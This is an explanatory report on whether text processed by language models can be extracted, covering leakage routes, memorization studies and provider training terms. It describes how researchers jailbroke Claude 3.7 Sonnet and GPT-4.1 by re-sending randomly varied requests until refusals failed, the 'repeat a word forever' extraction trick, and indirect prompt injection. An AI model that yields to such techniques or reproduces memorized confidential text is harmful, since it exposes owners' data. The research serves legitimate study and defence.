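# Data extraction from language models, and whether anything they touch should be treated as public

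## What does the claim mean, and by what routes can data get out?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Training on large amounts of text sets the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine what it produces. For each response, the model also receives a context, which is everything it is given to work with, such as instructions, the conversation so far, retrieved documents, stored memories and tool results. An agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, fetch pages, send messages or run commands.

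Many organisations would like agents that read across mailboxes, shared drives and customer records. This conflicts with a common security rule that an organisation should treat everything a language model has seen as public, because anyone can extract it with little effort. The rule has several wordings and no agreed author. SAS (2025), a software company, warned on its blog that an employee who asks a chatbot to summarise a confidential contract is feeding the contract to "a public source" that could share it with other users. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, offers no guarantee that information in a query "won't be fed back to another user at a later date".

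The rule appeals to people who deploy agents because it is short, requires no knowledge of how a particular product works, and replaces a long series of judgments about permissions with one decision about whether to give the model the data at all. It also addresses a recognised risk, since OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, has a separate entry for the exposure of confidential data through a model's output, *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*. But if people followed the rule literally, they would have to treat connecting an agent to a mailbox as publishing the mailbox, and they could not justify giving an agent broad read access to anything confidential.

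### One document's path through a system

*Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), a talk by a security architect at the chip maker NVIDIA, describes a small case. Someone keeps notes on job candidates as files on a company laptop. He builds an application that uses a cloud model to answer questions about the notes. He asks it for a summary of his recent interviews and gets a good one.

To produce that summary, the application searched the notes for passages that matched the question and pasted them into the model's context, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Copying the notes in by hand would also have put their text in the context. The company that hosts the model logged both the prompt and the response, so its log now holds long verbatim excerpts of the notes as well as the summary. Harang asks whether the people who can open that log are the people who had permission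 to read the notes, which nothing in the design guarantees.

If the assistant has a memory feature, software around the model may also save facts from the conversation and place them in later contexts, where a candidate's name could turn up in an unrelated task. The provider may also use stored conversations as training material. In *ChatGPT and large language models* (2023), written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C and Paul J said that providers would "almost certainly" use stored queries to develop the service or the model at some point.

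The conversation does not change the model's weights. Much of the rule's intuitive appeal comes from the idea that the model learns the notes by reading them, as a person would, and can then repeat them to the next user. David C and Paul J rejected that idea in March 2023, explaining that a query does not add its contents to the model for others to query. *Memento-Skills* (2026) reports that most agents run on models whose weights are frozen during use, and *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) finds that production assistants overwhelmingly leave the weights unchanged and store information about users in the context. Once the response is finished, therefore, the interview notes remain only where software saved a copy.

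The gap between use and training can be short, however. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, collects billions of tokens of user interactions, distils them into reward signals, adjusts the weights and tests the result in about five hours. This is still a separate training step that the company chooses to run, and a reward signal contains much less information than the text it came from. Experiments would be needed to show how much of one user's text could survive the process. Providers also have some reason to move memory into the weights themselves. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* tested the usual method of repeatedly summarising a long conversation to make it fit, which kept 36.8% of the knowledge after three rounds. Training the same material into a small add-on to the weights kept 80.4%. If providers adopt that training method, the claim that a query does not change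 the weights may no longer hold.

### Four routes out

Someone else could get hold of the notes at several points along their path. PortSwigger's *Web LLM attacks*, a guide from a maker of web security tools, lists the training set, the prompt and the programming interfaces open to the model as common sources of data for an attacker. The computers that carry and store the request are a fourth route.

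An attacker can extract data from a model's weights by querying the model until the text appears. This works only if the text was in the training data and the model memorized it, meaning that it stored the specific text in its weights and gives it unusually high probability. An attacker cannot get the interview notes this way unless a later training run included them.

An attacker can extract data from the context by getting an assistant to reveal it in its answers. The assistant must have the notes in its context or be able to retrieve them, so the attacker has to share the assistant or its document store with the victim, as a colleague at the same company might. Two strangers in separate conversations with the same model share its weights but, if the service works as designed, no context. The phrase "whatever the model has seen" doesn't distinguish between data in the weights and data in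 the context.

Data can also leak through an agent's tools, even if the attacker never talks to the model. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read, and the agent follows them and sends him the data. This works because, as *Agentic AI and Security* (2025) puts it, LLMs have no rigorous way to separate instructions from data. Willison, a programmer who writes about these attacks, uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

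The last route is through the machines that carry and store the request, and it doesn't involve the model. Data can leak from the provider's logs, or from intermediary services that are less visible to the customer. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* (2026) describes requests that pass through several such services on their way to a model, each of which can read the requests in plain text.

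A working agent has more ways for data to enter and leave than the interview application did. *From Prompts to Pwns* (Lynch and Harang, 2025), a talk by two members of NVIDIA's security staff, maps these flows in a diagram that the speakers call incomplete. The inputs include user input, web pages, database records, tool descriptions and tool results, and the outputs include tool calls, text on a screen, running code and log entries. Conversation history, memory across sessions and work delegated to other agents appear as both inputs and outputs, so text that leaves the model in one response can return in a later one, which a different person may read.

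Researchers have studied memorization longer than the other problems, and it best fits the rule's wording about what a model "has seen". Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that it has drawn attention away from the rest. They sort privacy incidents involving language models into five types according to whose data leaks, who sees it and what part the model plays. They also classified 1,322 papers on AI and privacy from eight leading conferences between 2016 and 2025 by the type of incident each could help with. The table lists their types and counts beside the four routes.

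| Incident type | Part the model plays | Who sees the data | Share of papers | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data leakage | Data store | Users, bystanders | 48.4% | Weights |
| Direct chat leakage, through a breached provider or uninformed consent | Not directly involved | Bystanders, courts, malicious third parties | 43.6% | Machines that carry and store the request |
| Indirect chat and context leakage | Autonomous agent | Malicious third parties, bystanders | 2.0% | Context through answers; tools |
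| Inference of personal attributes from innocuous data | Inference engine | Malicious users | 5.8% | None |
| Aggregation of scattered public facts | Search engine | Malicious users | 0.2% | None |

The last two rows describe real harms that have little to do with the rule. A model that works out where someone took a photograph, or gathers a stranger's details from across the web, has not released a confidential document entrusted to it. Three types do concern such documents. One is memorization, and another, which covers agents, accounts for 2% of the papers.

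Those shares are a rough measure of researchers' attention. Mireshghallah and Li had GPT-4.1 sort the papers, and it was 96% accurate on a sample of 50 that they checked. Much of the 43.6% is work on ways to avoid sending data to a central server, and some of that work is older than chatbots. The claim that attention and harm are badly matched rests on the incidents they collected, since nobody has a comparable count of victims by type. The incidents are enough to support the narrower point that a model's memory of its training text is only one way for data to escape.

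### What "public" would have to mean

For the purpose of testing the rule, data are public if anyone can get them with little effort and without permission. Many people in a hospital can open a patient's record, and thieves sometimes steal such records, but nobody would call them public. Likewise, a prompt in a provider's log is not public just because an authorised engineer may read it or a thief may copy it. Both are good reasons for care, but a stranger cannot simply ask for the prompt. A leak also counts as a test of the rule only if the data were confidential to begin with, so a model that recites a well-known web page has disclosed nothing. Mireshghallah (2024) notes in lecture slides that most training data comes from the web, and asks whether all of it is therefore public.

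With that definition the rule splits into three claims, which people tend to run together.

Taken literally, the claim means that anyone can retrieve the data a model has processed. The SAS and Isle of Man warnings are close to this reading, although both describe such retrieval only as a possibility. Users have occasionally seen each other's conversations. Mireshghallah and Li cite a flaw in Meta AI's chatbot, reported in July 2025, that let people view other users' private prompts and the answers. They class it as a failure of the service around the model. The leak was serious, but it is not evidence that models reveal the data they process.

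On the conditional reading, anyone who can write to the context or read the output can retrieve what is in the context. The closest published form is a principle from Lynch and Harang: "If the LLM can see it, the attacker can use it". Its scope depends on who counts as the attacker. A year earlier, Harang had defined the term as anyone who can get content into a model's prompt, and warned that retrieval and tools greatly enlarge that group. The attacker could be everyone who knows the address if an agent reads incoming email, but may be nobody if the agent reads only files its owner wrote. Lynch and Harang advise processing untrusted and sensitive data separately, which would be pointless if the sensitive data were already public.

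The precautionary reading is advice to design as if the data were public, not a claim about what attackers can do. David C and Paul J advised against sending a public LLM any query that would cause trouble if it became public, because the provider can read the queries, someone may hack or leak the stored queries, and a company with a different approach to privacy may buy the provider. But they thought organisational data might be acceptable in a model that an organisation hosts itself, after a security assessment. For models from a cloud provider, they referred readers to the terms of use.

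"Treat it as public" is a precaution, which can't be true or false, so it should be judged by what it prevents and the burdens it imposes. It is also ambiguous. It is sensible advice for someone deciding what to paste into a free chatbot. But as an instruction for handling data that a model has already processed, it would mean dropping access controls, because public data needs none. Harang recommends the opposite, that developers treat prompts and responses as private by default and avoid logging them.

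### Four questions for each route

In a guide to using sensitive information with chatbots, Bradshaw (2026) suggests that users ask how much the model already knows, how bad disclosure would be, who or what else could get access, and whether there is a safer way. These questions suit someone deciding on a single upload, but comparing the routes by which data can get out requires questions from the attacker's point of view.

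Routes differ in the access an attacker needs. Some require only an account that anyone can open, while others require a seat at the same company, the ability to get an email in front of an agent, or control of a server on the request's path. The literal reading of the claim depends on this difference, because a route that requires a privileged position does not make data available to everyone.

Mireshghallah reports that researchers recovered more than 10,000 examples of ChatGPT's training data for $200 in queries, or at most two cents each. This much-cited figure helps explain why "little effort" sounds right. But the $200 bought text from somewhere in the training data, and the figure doesn't show whether the same amount would buy a specific person's record.

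The usual measure of how often an attack works is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach their goal in a given test. A low rate offers little protection if the attacker can keep trying. When each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so an attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred tries. Attempts are rarely independent in practice, so the formula is only a guide. The average cost of a success is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*. A defender who cannot reduce *p* to zero can still limit *n*, for instance by capping how many queries an account may send.

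An attacker can't always tell real data from invention, because a language model picks each token from a probability distribution and will produce a convincing account number whether or not it has encountered one. Plausible email addresses are not sufficient evidence of a leak, according to a course page from Aalto University. Researchers can check by comparing the output with the training text, or by planting a canary, a unique fake secret whose later use shows that somebody obtained it. In the routing study that Help Net Security reported, 17 of 400 free routers touched cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as canaries. An outsider who queries a model to extract data from its weights usually has neither the training text nor a canary. If one answer in a hundred is genuine, he may not know which, whereas a thief with a copy of the provider's log has the real text.

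## How much of its training data can be pulled back out of a model?

Extracting training data memorized in a model's weights requires the least access of any route, since an attacker only needs to query the model. The data he can recover depends on what the model memorized, which is a small and uneven part of its training data.

### Why models memorize some text

Training adjusts a model's weights to make the actual next token at each point in a text more probable. Most of these adjustments strengthen patterns that many texts share, such as grammar or the usual layout of a news report. The weights can't store all the training text word for word. OLMo 3 32B, a model with published training data, has 32 billion weights and trained on about 6 trillion tokens, or nearly 190 tokens for each weight. But if the same software licence appears thousands of times, the weights are adjusted towards the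 same sequence of tokens each time, and the model comes to store the exact wording as well as the general style of licences.

Estimates of how much training data models memorize vary widely. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier work that puts the share between 0.1% and 10% of training sequences, and lists duplication among the factors that make memorization more likely.

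Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, give some indirect evidence that models given little or no prompt tend to reproduce the text that occurs most often in their training data. They took three models with fully public training data, including OLMo 3 32B, and searched that data for the text the models produced. When they prompted with sentences that do not occur in the training data, at most 0.03% of the outputs were complete copies of training text at least 50 tokens long. When they prompted with the first 50 tokens of real training documents, the figure was between 0.14% and 0.52%. With no prompt, or with a single common word, the models reproduced about as much training text as they did from the real openings, or more, in three of the four pairings of model and training data. Most of that text was licences, code and templates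 that occur many times in the data.

Larger models memorize more. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, counted the sequences in *The Great Gatsby* that Meta's Llama 2 models would reproduce almost exactly at least once in a thousand tries when given the preceding 50 tokens. They found 240 for the model with 7 billion weights, 535 for the one with 13 billion and 4,324 for the one with 70 billion.

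Extraction also becomes more likely as the known prefix, the text just before the part the attacker wants, gets longer. A longer prefix narrows down what should come next. Many letters open with the same greeting, but few documents share their first 50 tokens unless one is a copy of the other. In *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied models that fill in masked tokens in any order instead of writing from left to right. The more of the correct surrounding text they supplied, the better the chance of recovering the missing part.

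### The standard test

To test whether a model has memorized a passage, researchers usually take 100 tokens of its training text and prompt it with the first 50. The model continues by greedy decoding, which means always picking the most probable next token. If its next 50 tokens match the original exactly, researchers count the passage as extracted.

Fifty tokens are about 37 words. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that a match this long is very unlikely to be a coincidence, whereas a shorter one may be a stock phrase or text that the prompt gave away. In the extreme case, a user types the first line of a novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it, which reveals nothing about the weights. Cooper wrote the note because people preparing copyright lawsuits had asked him about *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), which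 reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book after further training (fine-tuning) on other books. That figure counts matches as short as five words, and the prompts contained detailed plot summaries that often shared phrases with the book. Cooper accepts that some of the longer matches in the same experiments, running to hundreds of words, are real extraction.

The test is a good way to measure memorization but a poor model of theft, because the tester already has the whole passage and uses half as the prompt and the other half to check the answer. Someone trying to steal a confidential report will rarely have its first page to use as a prompt.

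Greedy decoding also gives a yes or no, although chatbots normally sample from the probable tokens and can answer the same prompt differently each time. The newer, probabilistic version of the test therefore computes *p*, the probability that one sampled answer will contain the target text. *p* is the product of the probabilities of the target text's tokens, each given everything before it. Anyone who can run the model directly can calculate *p* by passing the known text through the model once, without sampling.

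Cooper and colleagues calculated that the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 1 would reproduce one passage of *The Great Gatsby* exactly with probability *p* = 0.1431, or about once in seven tries. The standard test misses this because it checks only the single most probable continuation, which differs slightly from Fitzgerald's wording.

The earlier formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, applies more closely here than it does to most attacks, since each answer to the same prompt is a fresh draw from the same distribution. To find how many samples give a 95% chance of seeing the text at least once, set it equal to 0.95 and solve for *n*:

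*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

At *p* = 0.1431, it takes 20 samples. At *p* = 0.001, which researchers often use as the lowest probability that counts as extractable, it takes 2,995. Generating that many samples of a short passage takes little compute, but only about three of them would be right.

A probability of 0.001 is very high for a sequence of 50 tokens. To reach it, the model must give the correct tokens an average probability of about 0.87 (geometric mean). Ordinary prose is much less predictable than that, because several words would be reasonable at most points in a sentence.

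### Text that comes out slightly changed

A model that reproduces a memo with one comma moved has still leaked it, but exact matching misses such cases. Cooper and colleagues set out to measure how many it misses. They define near-verbatim extraction as getting any version within a small number of edits of the original. In most of their experiments, the limit is five tokens inserted, deleted or replaced. The probability of near-verbatim extraction is the sum of the probabilities of all those versions.

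There are too many near-copies of a passage to add up all their probabilities. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace just one or two tokens in a sequence of 50. Sampling is also slow, because a reliable estimate of a probability near 0.001 takes around 100,000 samples. Researchers instead adapted beam search, an old method for finding probable sequences. At each step, the program extends 20 partial texts by their most probable next tokens and keeps the 20 most probable results. At the end, it adds up the probabilities of the finished texts that are close enough to the original. This total is a lower bound, because the search may miss some versions but never overcounts. The search takes about as much computation as 20 samples.

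For the Gatsby passage above, the probability rose from 0.1431 to at least 0.716. The differences between versions were often trivial, such as a space after a dash. The standard test extracted 0.61% of 10,000 sequences from the Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an earlier model in the OLMo series. Counting exact text with a probability of at least 0.001 raised the rate to 1.42%, and counting near-verbatim text as well raised it to 2.57%, about four times the standard test's rate. The rates stayed close to zero on 5,000 sequences from Wikipedia text written after the model's training.

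The harm this does to a victim depends on the kind of data. An almost exact copy of a strategy paper gives away its contents, but a password with one wrong character is useless. The method suits an auditor better than an attacker, because it needs a copy of the text to compare with and the model's token probabilities, which companies that sell access to a model typically don't reveal.

### The first attacks, 2021 to 2023

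Early results led people to think of extraction as easy. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of training sequences word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, using only queries, as Luo and colleagues recount. Some of the sequences were rare or sensitive. Much of the recovered text came from samples that the researchers generated without a prompt, and it included licences, code and other duplicated text. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues found that extraction rose consistently with model size and with the number of times a text was repeated in training.

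Both studies used models that simply continue a text. A chatbot has been further trained to follow instructions, so if a user pastes in half a paragraph, it tends to comment on it rather than finish it. In 2023 Milad Nasr and colleagues found a way around this. According to Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), they asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to repeat a single word forever, and it eventually departed from its usual behaviour and produced training text. OpenAI had not published the training data, so Nasr's group counted an answer only if at least 50 tokens in a row matched a large collection of text that the model had probably trained on. The longest match was slightly over 4,000 characters.

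The figure Mireshghallah quotes, more than 10,000 examples for $200, comes from this study. The prompts were unrelated to the passages the model produced, so the attackers could not choose what they got. They collected the output and then searched for it in text they already had.

### Whole books from commercial models

Ahmed and colleagues instead picked particular books in advance and tried to extract as much of each as possible from four commercial models: Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3. The experiments ran from mid-August to mid-September 2025.

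In the first of two phases, the researchers gave the model part of a book's opening, usually from its first sentence or two, and asked it to continue with the original wording. They moved to the second phase if one unbroken stretch of the answer matched at least 60% of the words they had held back. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied at once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers used a known jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's trained refusals. They randomly varied the spelling and formatting of the request and sent one version after another until one worked, with a limit of 10,000 versions per book.

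In the second phase, they kept asking the model to continue, sometimes hundreds of times, without giving it any more of the book. They stopped when the model refused, produced an ending, or used up the query budget.

They scored the results by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that came back in long passages, in the right order and almost unchanged. A program finds every run of words shared by the book and the output, and joins runs separated by no more than two words. It drops anything shorter than 20 words, joins what is left across gaps of up to ten words, and then drops anything shorter than 100 words. Only the matching words count, so this rule is much stricter than the usual 37-word one. The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, which produced the most striking figures.

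| Model | Variations tried before one worked | Near-verbatim recall | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No jailbreak needed | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No jailbreak needed | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Even the 4.0% from GPT-4.1 is about 3,200 words, or most of a first chapter. The model then refused to continue. When the researchers restarted at each chapter, supplying its first sentence and retrying after refusals, they extracted more text, so the refusal had hidden some of what the model had memorized. The researchers warn against ranking the four models by these numbers because they tuned the settings separately for each model and mostly report a single run per book.

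Few other books could be extracted so completely. The researchers tried 13 and chose most of them because an open model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorized them heavily. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced at least 94% of four books: the Harry Potter novel, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. But most experiments with books still in copyright recovered 10% or less, and *The Duchess War* did not get past the first phase with any model. Neither did a novel published at the end of July 2025, after the models' training cutoffs, which the researchers included as a check.

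The cost depended more on the provider's rates than on the amount of text. The second phase often cost over $100 per book with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ($134.87 for *The Hobbit*), but typically less than $1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures exclude the first phase, though the researchers describe the jailbreak as cheap. They also note that there are easier ways to pirate a book.

Failed extractions are as informative as successful ones for anyone worried about confidential text, because a model that stopped reproducing a book usually kept writing. GPT-4.1 produced no passage of *A Game of Thrones* long enough to count as extracted, but it did write a fluent scene with the right characters and setting and roughly the right events. The researchers knew the scene was invented only because they could compare it with the novel.

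Newer models have since superseded all four. The researchers told the companies about their results in September 2025, and by the end of November Anthropic no longer offered the Claude 3.7 Sonnet series in its chat application. In December the procedure still worked on some of the systems. Nobody seems to have published the same experiment on newer commercial models, so it is unclear whether they resist extraction better.

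Some recent studies check newer models for copied text, but only as a side issue. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) had models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, write research papers from a real paper's title and abstract, then checked the GPT models' output for runs of 8 and 13 words shared with the body of the real paper. *ReproBAIT* (2026), a test of whether agents can rebuild tools for biology, checked code by Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for runs of at least 25 tokens shared with the original software. Such checks can catch copying during ordinary work, but they provide little evidence about what happens when an attacker tries to make a model copy. In 2025, two models that refused a direct request reproduced long passages once the request was suitably garbled.

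### Text the model never trained on

A model can sometimes complete a text correctly without having memorized it. If a sentence begins with a well-known person's name and "was born in", a capable model may get the rest right from general knowledge. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) argue in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* that an extraction result therefore means little until someone has run the same procedure on similar text that cannot have been in the model's training data.

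In one example, Cooper and colleagues tested a method that searches for a short, specially optimised prompt that makes a model output a given sentence. Its inventors had demonstrated it on a famous remark by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky and took success as a sign of memorization. Cooper and colleagues repeated this with Llama 2 13B, but the method worked just as well on something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained. The method therefore can't show whether the model memorized Gretzky's remark.

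Researchers used Wikipedia to measure how much apparent extraction could be good guessing. They ran the standard test on 5,000 passages from articles that OLMo 2 32B had trained on and 5,000 from articles dated after its training data ends. When the model had to produce only the next 10 tokens, it succeeded on 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the newer ones, so about 24% of the apparent extraction could have been guessing. When it had to produce 50 tokens, it succeeded on 0.74% of the training passages and one of the newer passages, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

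Their remedy is to set the threshold using unseen text. Suppose a researcher will accept one false alarm in a thousand. He computes *p* for 5,000 unseen passages, ranks the results, and takes the fifth highest as the threshold. A passage from the training data counts as memorized only if its *p* is higher. For this to work, the unseen passages must resemble the training passages in source, format and length. At that error rate, after subtracting the expected false alarms, 2.64% of passages counted as memorized with 50-token endings and 1.06% with 10-token endings, although the raw success rates were higher for the shorter endings.

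Other researchers go further and conclude that extraction is poor evidence of memorization in general, since models can complete text that was not in their training data. Cooper and colleagues counter that supposedly unseen text often has near-copies in the training data, and that when a model gives a long passage a far higher probability than comparable unseen text, something other than luck must explain it. The evidence from Wikipedia supports them for passages of 50 tokens, but it also supports the complaint about short passages.

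The same comparison applied to whole books shows how far memorization and practical extraction can differ. The researchers paired books that Llama 3.1 70B had trained on with newer books by the same authors. They removed quotations that were already in the training data, such as the lines from Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven" that recur in *Sunrise on the Reaping*. In the remaining text of the newer books, the highest probabilities the model assigned to a 50-token passage were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. A passage in the older book counts as memorized if its probability is above that level, and 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualified.

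Most of this text would never come out. For a passage with *p* = 10⁻²¹, an attacker would need about 3 × 10²¹ samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it once, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand queries per second. With a budget of 100,000 queries per passage, the attacker could expect to get 12.3% of the book exactly, or 18.7% if small changes are allowed, but would also need the 50 tokens before each passage. Cooper and colleagues propose using the term "extractable memorization" only for text that has a probability above the baseline and can be extracted with a realistic number of queries.

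Another of the books, *Killer Instinct*, was also in the training data, but only one 50-token passage from it rose above the baseline. Llama 3.1 70B had trained on the entire novel and retained almost nothing of it that this method could detect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that anyone can extract whatever a model was trained on.

Much of this evidence comes from overlapping groups of researchers. Cooper is an author of the experiments with commercial models, the near-verbatim study and the work on baselines. This overlap is less worrying because the work on baselines criticises earlier studies, including the near-verbatim one, for using unseen text only as an informal check. The experiments with commercial models can't meet the new standard, because the models' makers don't reveal the probabilities, and the experiments tested only one unseen novel. Even so, coincidence is not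 a plausible explanation for a model reproducing 6,000 words of a novel in order.

### What this means for a private document

Nearly all of these experiments used text that the researchers already had, because they needed its opening as a prompt and the rest to check the output. A famous novel is close to ideal for this. Copies and quotations of it are all over the web, which makes the model more likely to memorize it. Anyone can also look up its first sentence and check the output against a printed copy.

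The notes on job candidates from the earlier example give an attacker none of these advantages. If a provider did train on them, they would probably appear once. Only people who had already seen the notes would know how they begin or could check what came out. Wikipedia is a much easier target, since other sites copy it freely. Even so, when given 50 tokens of each passage, the most sensitive method extracted only 2.57% of the Wikipedia sequences from a model with 32 billion weights.

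That figure may not apply to private documents, whose true rate could be lower or, for some unusual kinds of record, higher. A failed extraction attempt also doesn't prove that a text is absent from the weights, as the later chapters from GPT-4.1 showed. Larger models have so far memorized more. An attacker who will take anyone's data has much better odds than one who wants a particular file, because even a small percentage of a training set with trillions of tokens is a lot of text. Some of the text extracted from GPT-2 in 2021 was sensitive.

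The experiments show that someone who knows how a famous or often repeated text begins can sometimes extract long stretches of it for a few dollars, and occasionally nearly all of it for about a hundred. They offer no comparable evidence for a confidential document that appeared only once in the training data. An owner who wants a guarantee rather than just favourable odds has to keep the document out of the training data, or rely on a developer who used differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any one record can change the model's behaviour.

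## Can private text given to a chatbot come out of a later model?

Four things have to happen before a stranger can get the interview notes out of a later model. The provider has to keep the conversation, the provider has to train a model on it, the model has to memorize the notes, and the stranger has to find a prompt that produces them and recognize that they are real. The overall chance is the product of the chance of each step given the ones before it, so bringing any one of these close to zero brings the overall chance close to zero too. Users have most control over the first two steps, through their settings and contracts.

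No public case seems to exist in which a stranger recovered another user's confidential document from the weights of a later model.

### Which conversations become training data

The terms for personal accounts differ sharply from those for business accounts. The table lists the personal terms of three providers, taken mainly from OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026).

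| Personal account | Default | How to stop training | What the provider may still use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro, from OpenAI | Training on | Turn off "Improve the model for everyone" | Conversations the user rates; sessions in Daybreak, a programme for sensitive security work |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max, from Anthropic | User chooses at sign-up | Turn off the model training setting | Conversations the user rates; conversations flagged for safety review |
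| Gemini, from Google | Activity saved by default for adults in 2024 | Turn off "Keep Activity" | Feedback and up to 24 hours of earlier chats; anonymized data made from chats |

Anthropic says its new terms let it train on chats if users "choose to allow" it, but Open Terms Archive's *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (2025) describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the terms permit training unless the user disables the setting. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company keeps conversations for five years if the user allows training and for 30 days otherwise.

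Rating a response is an exception to the training opt-out that users can easily trigger by accident. A user who has opted out and clicks thumbs-down under a bad summary of a contract may hand over the entire conversation, including the contract. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a separate setting that controls whether OpenAI may train on additional context from the user's coding environments. Changing the ChatGPT setting does not affect the Codex setting.

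Providers have different rules on using data from connected services to improve their models. Anthropic excludes the raw content of connected sources such as Google Drive, unless it is copied into the conversation. Google includes information from connected apps in the data it collects and may use to improve Gemini.

According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, opting out doesn't remove a user's data from models that the company has already trained or from training that has already started. In *Hoovered up as a data point*, Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. Many believed a provider could remove their information from a model afterwards, and only 7% had opted out of training. For most personal accounts, it is therefore safest to assume that the provider has permission to train on what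 the user types.

The default is the opposite for business customers. According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI doesn't train on data from its business products or its API (the interface through which other software calls the model) unless the customer opts in. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bar the company from training on customer content, which they class as the customer's confidential information. The company can change the terms with 30 days' notice, but not retroactively. Its *Service Specific Terms* make an exception for customers who join a programme that shares their data. Google promises not to use business customers' Workspace data to train models outside the customer's own domain without permission.

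Payment also matters for developers who use Google's models. Under Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024), the company does not use prompts from paid services to improve its products. It does use prompts from unpaid services, and human reviewers may read them. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK get the paid terms whether or not they pay. Elsewhere, a team that tests an agent on real customer records using the free quota, with billing switched off, has given Google permission to train on those records.

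Customers can't check these promises from outside. It is also unclear what providers do with conversations once they have permission to use them. In *It’s infuriatingly hard to understand how closed models train on their input*, Willison (2023) wanted to reassure people but couldn't, because the companies did not disclose enough. His best clue was OpenAI's account of InstructGPT, a model from 2022. OpenAI's staff removed personal details from prompts that customers had submitted, wrote good answers and ranked several of the model's own answers. The company then used the results to fine-tune GPT-3. Willison thought that text used in this way was unlikely to come out again, but he said he was guessing about ChatGPT. A provider could also put conversations directly into the text it trains on, which would give the model more opportunity to memorize them.

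### The Samsung case

The best-known example of this fear dates from spring 2023, when Korean newspapers reported that employees in Samsung's chip division had put confidential material into ChatGPT three times within about three weeks of the company allowing its use. Two had pasted in source code, and a third had submitted a meeting transcript to get minutes. In May, Bloomberg reported that Samsung had banned such tools on company devices, partly because it could not easily retrieve or delete data held on other companies' servers.

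Samsung's employees disclosed its secrets to OpenAI, which was reason enough for Samsung to act. But nobody appears to have shown publicly that any of the code later came out of a model. The lack of a public example is only weak evidence that the code couldn't be extracted, since a thief would have no reason to announce a success and a stranger might not recognise the code. Samsung had the original files, so it could have tested this by giving later models the first half of each file and comparing their output with the second half.

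### Would a model memorize text it saw once?

Researchers can measure this without exposing real data by planting a canary, an invented secret, in a model's training data. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) used canaries such as a sentence ending in a random number. After training, they compared the probability the model gave to the planted number with the probability it gave to every other number of the same form. Because the number is random, it can't be inferred from general knowledge, as ordinary prose sometimes can.

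The result is a score called exposure. If *R* is the set of all possible secrets and the planted secret *r* has a certain rank when the candidates are sorted by probability, then, as Savine (2024), in *AI Safety*, writes it,

exposure(*r*) = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ rank(*r*).

Suppose the planted secret is a random six-digit number, which has a million possible values. If the model ranks it first, its exposure is log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9. If the model ranks it 1,000th, its exposure is about 10, and an attacker who tries candidates in the model's order will need 1,000 guesses instead of the 500,000 he would need on average without the model. A model that has learned nothing about the secret will rank it at random, which gives an average exposure of about 1.4. The test therefore detects partial memorization long before the model would produce the secret unprompted.

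In 2019 experiments, a small translation model gave a fake social security number a far higher probability than chance after it was inserted once into the training data, and fully memorized it after four insertions. But the datasets in these experiments were small by current standards, and the models passed over them many times. A single sentence was a much larger share of the training data than one conversation would be among trillions of tokens.

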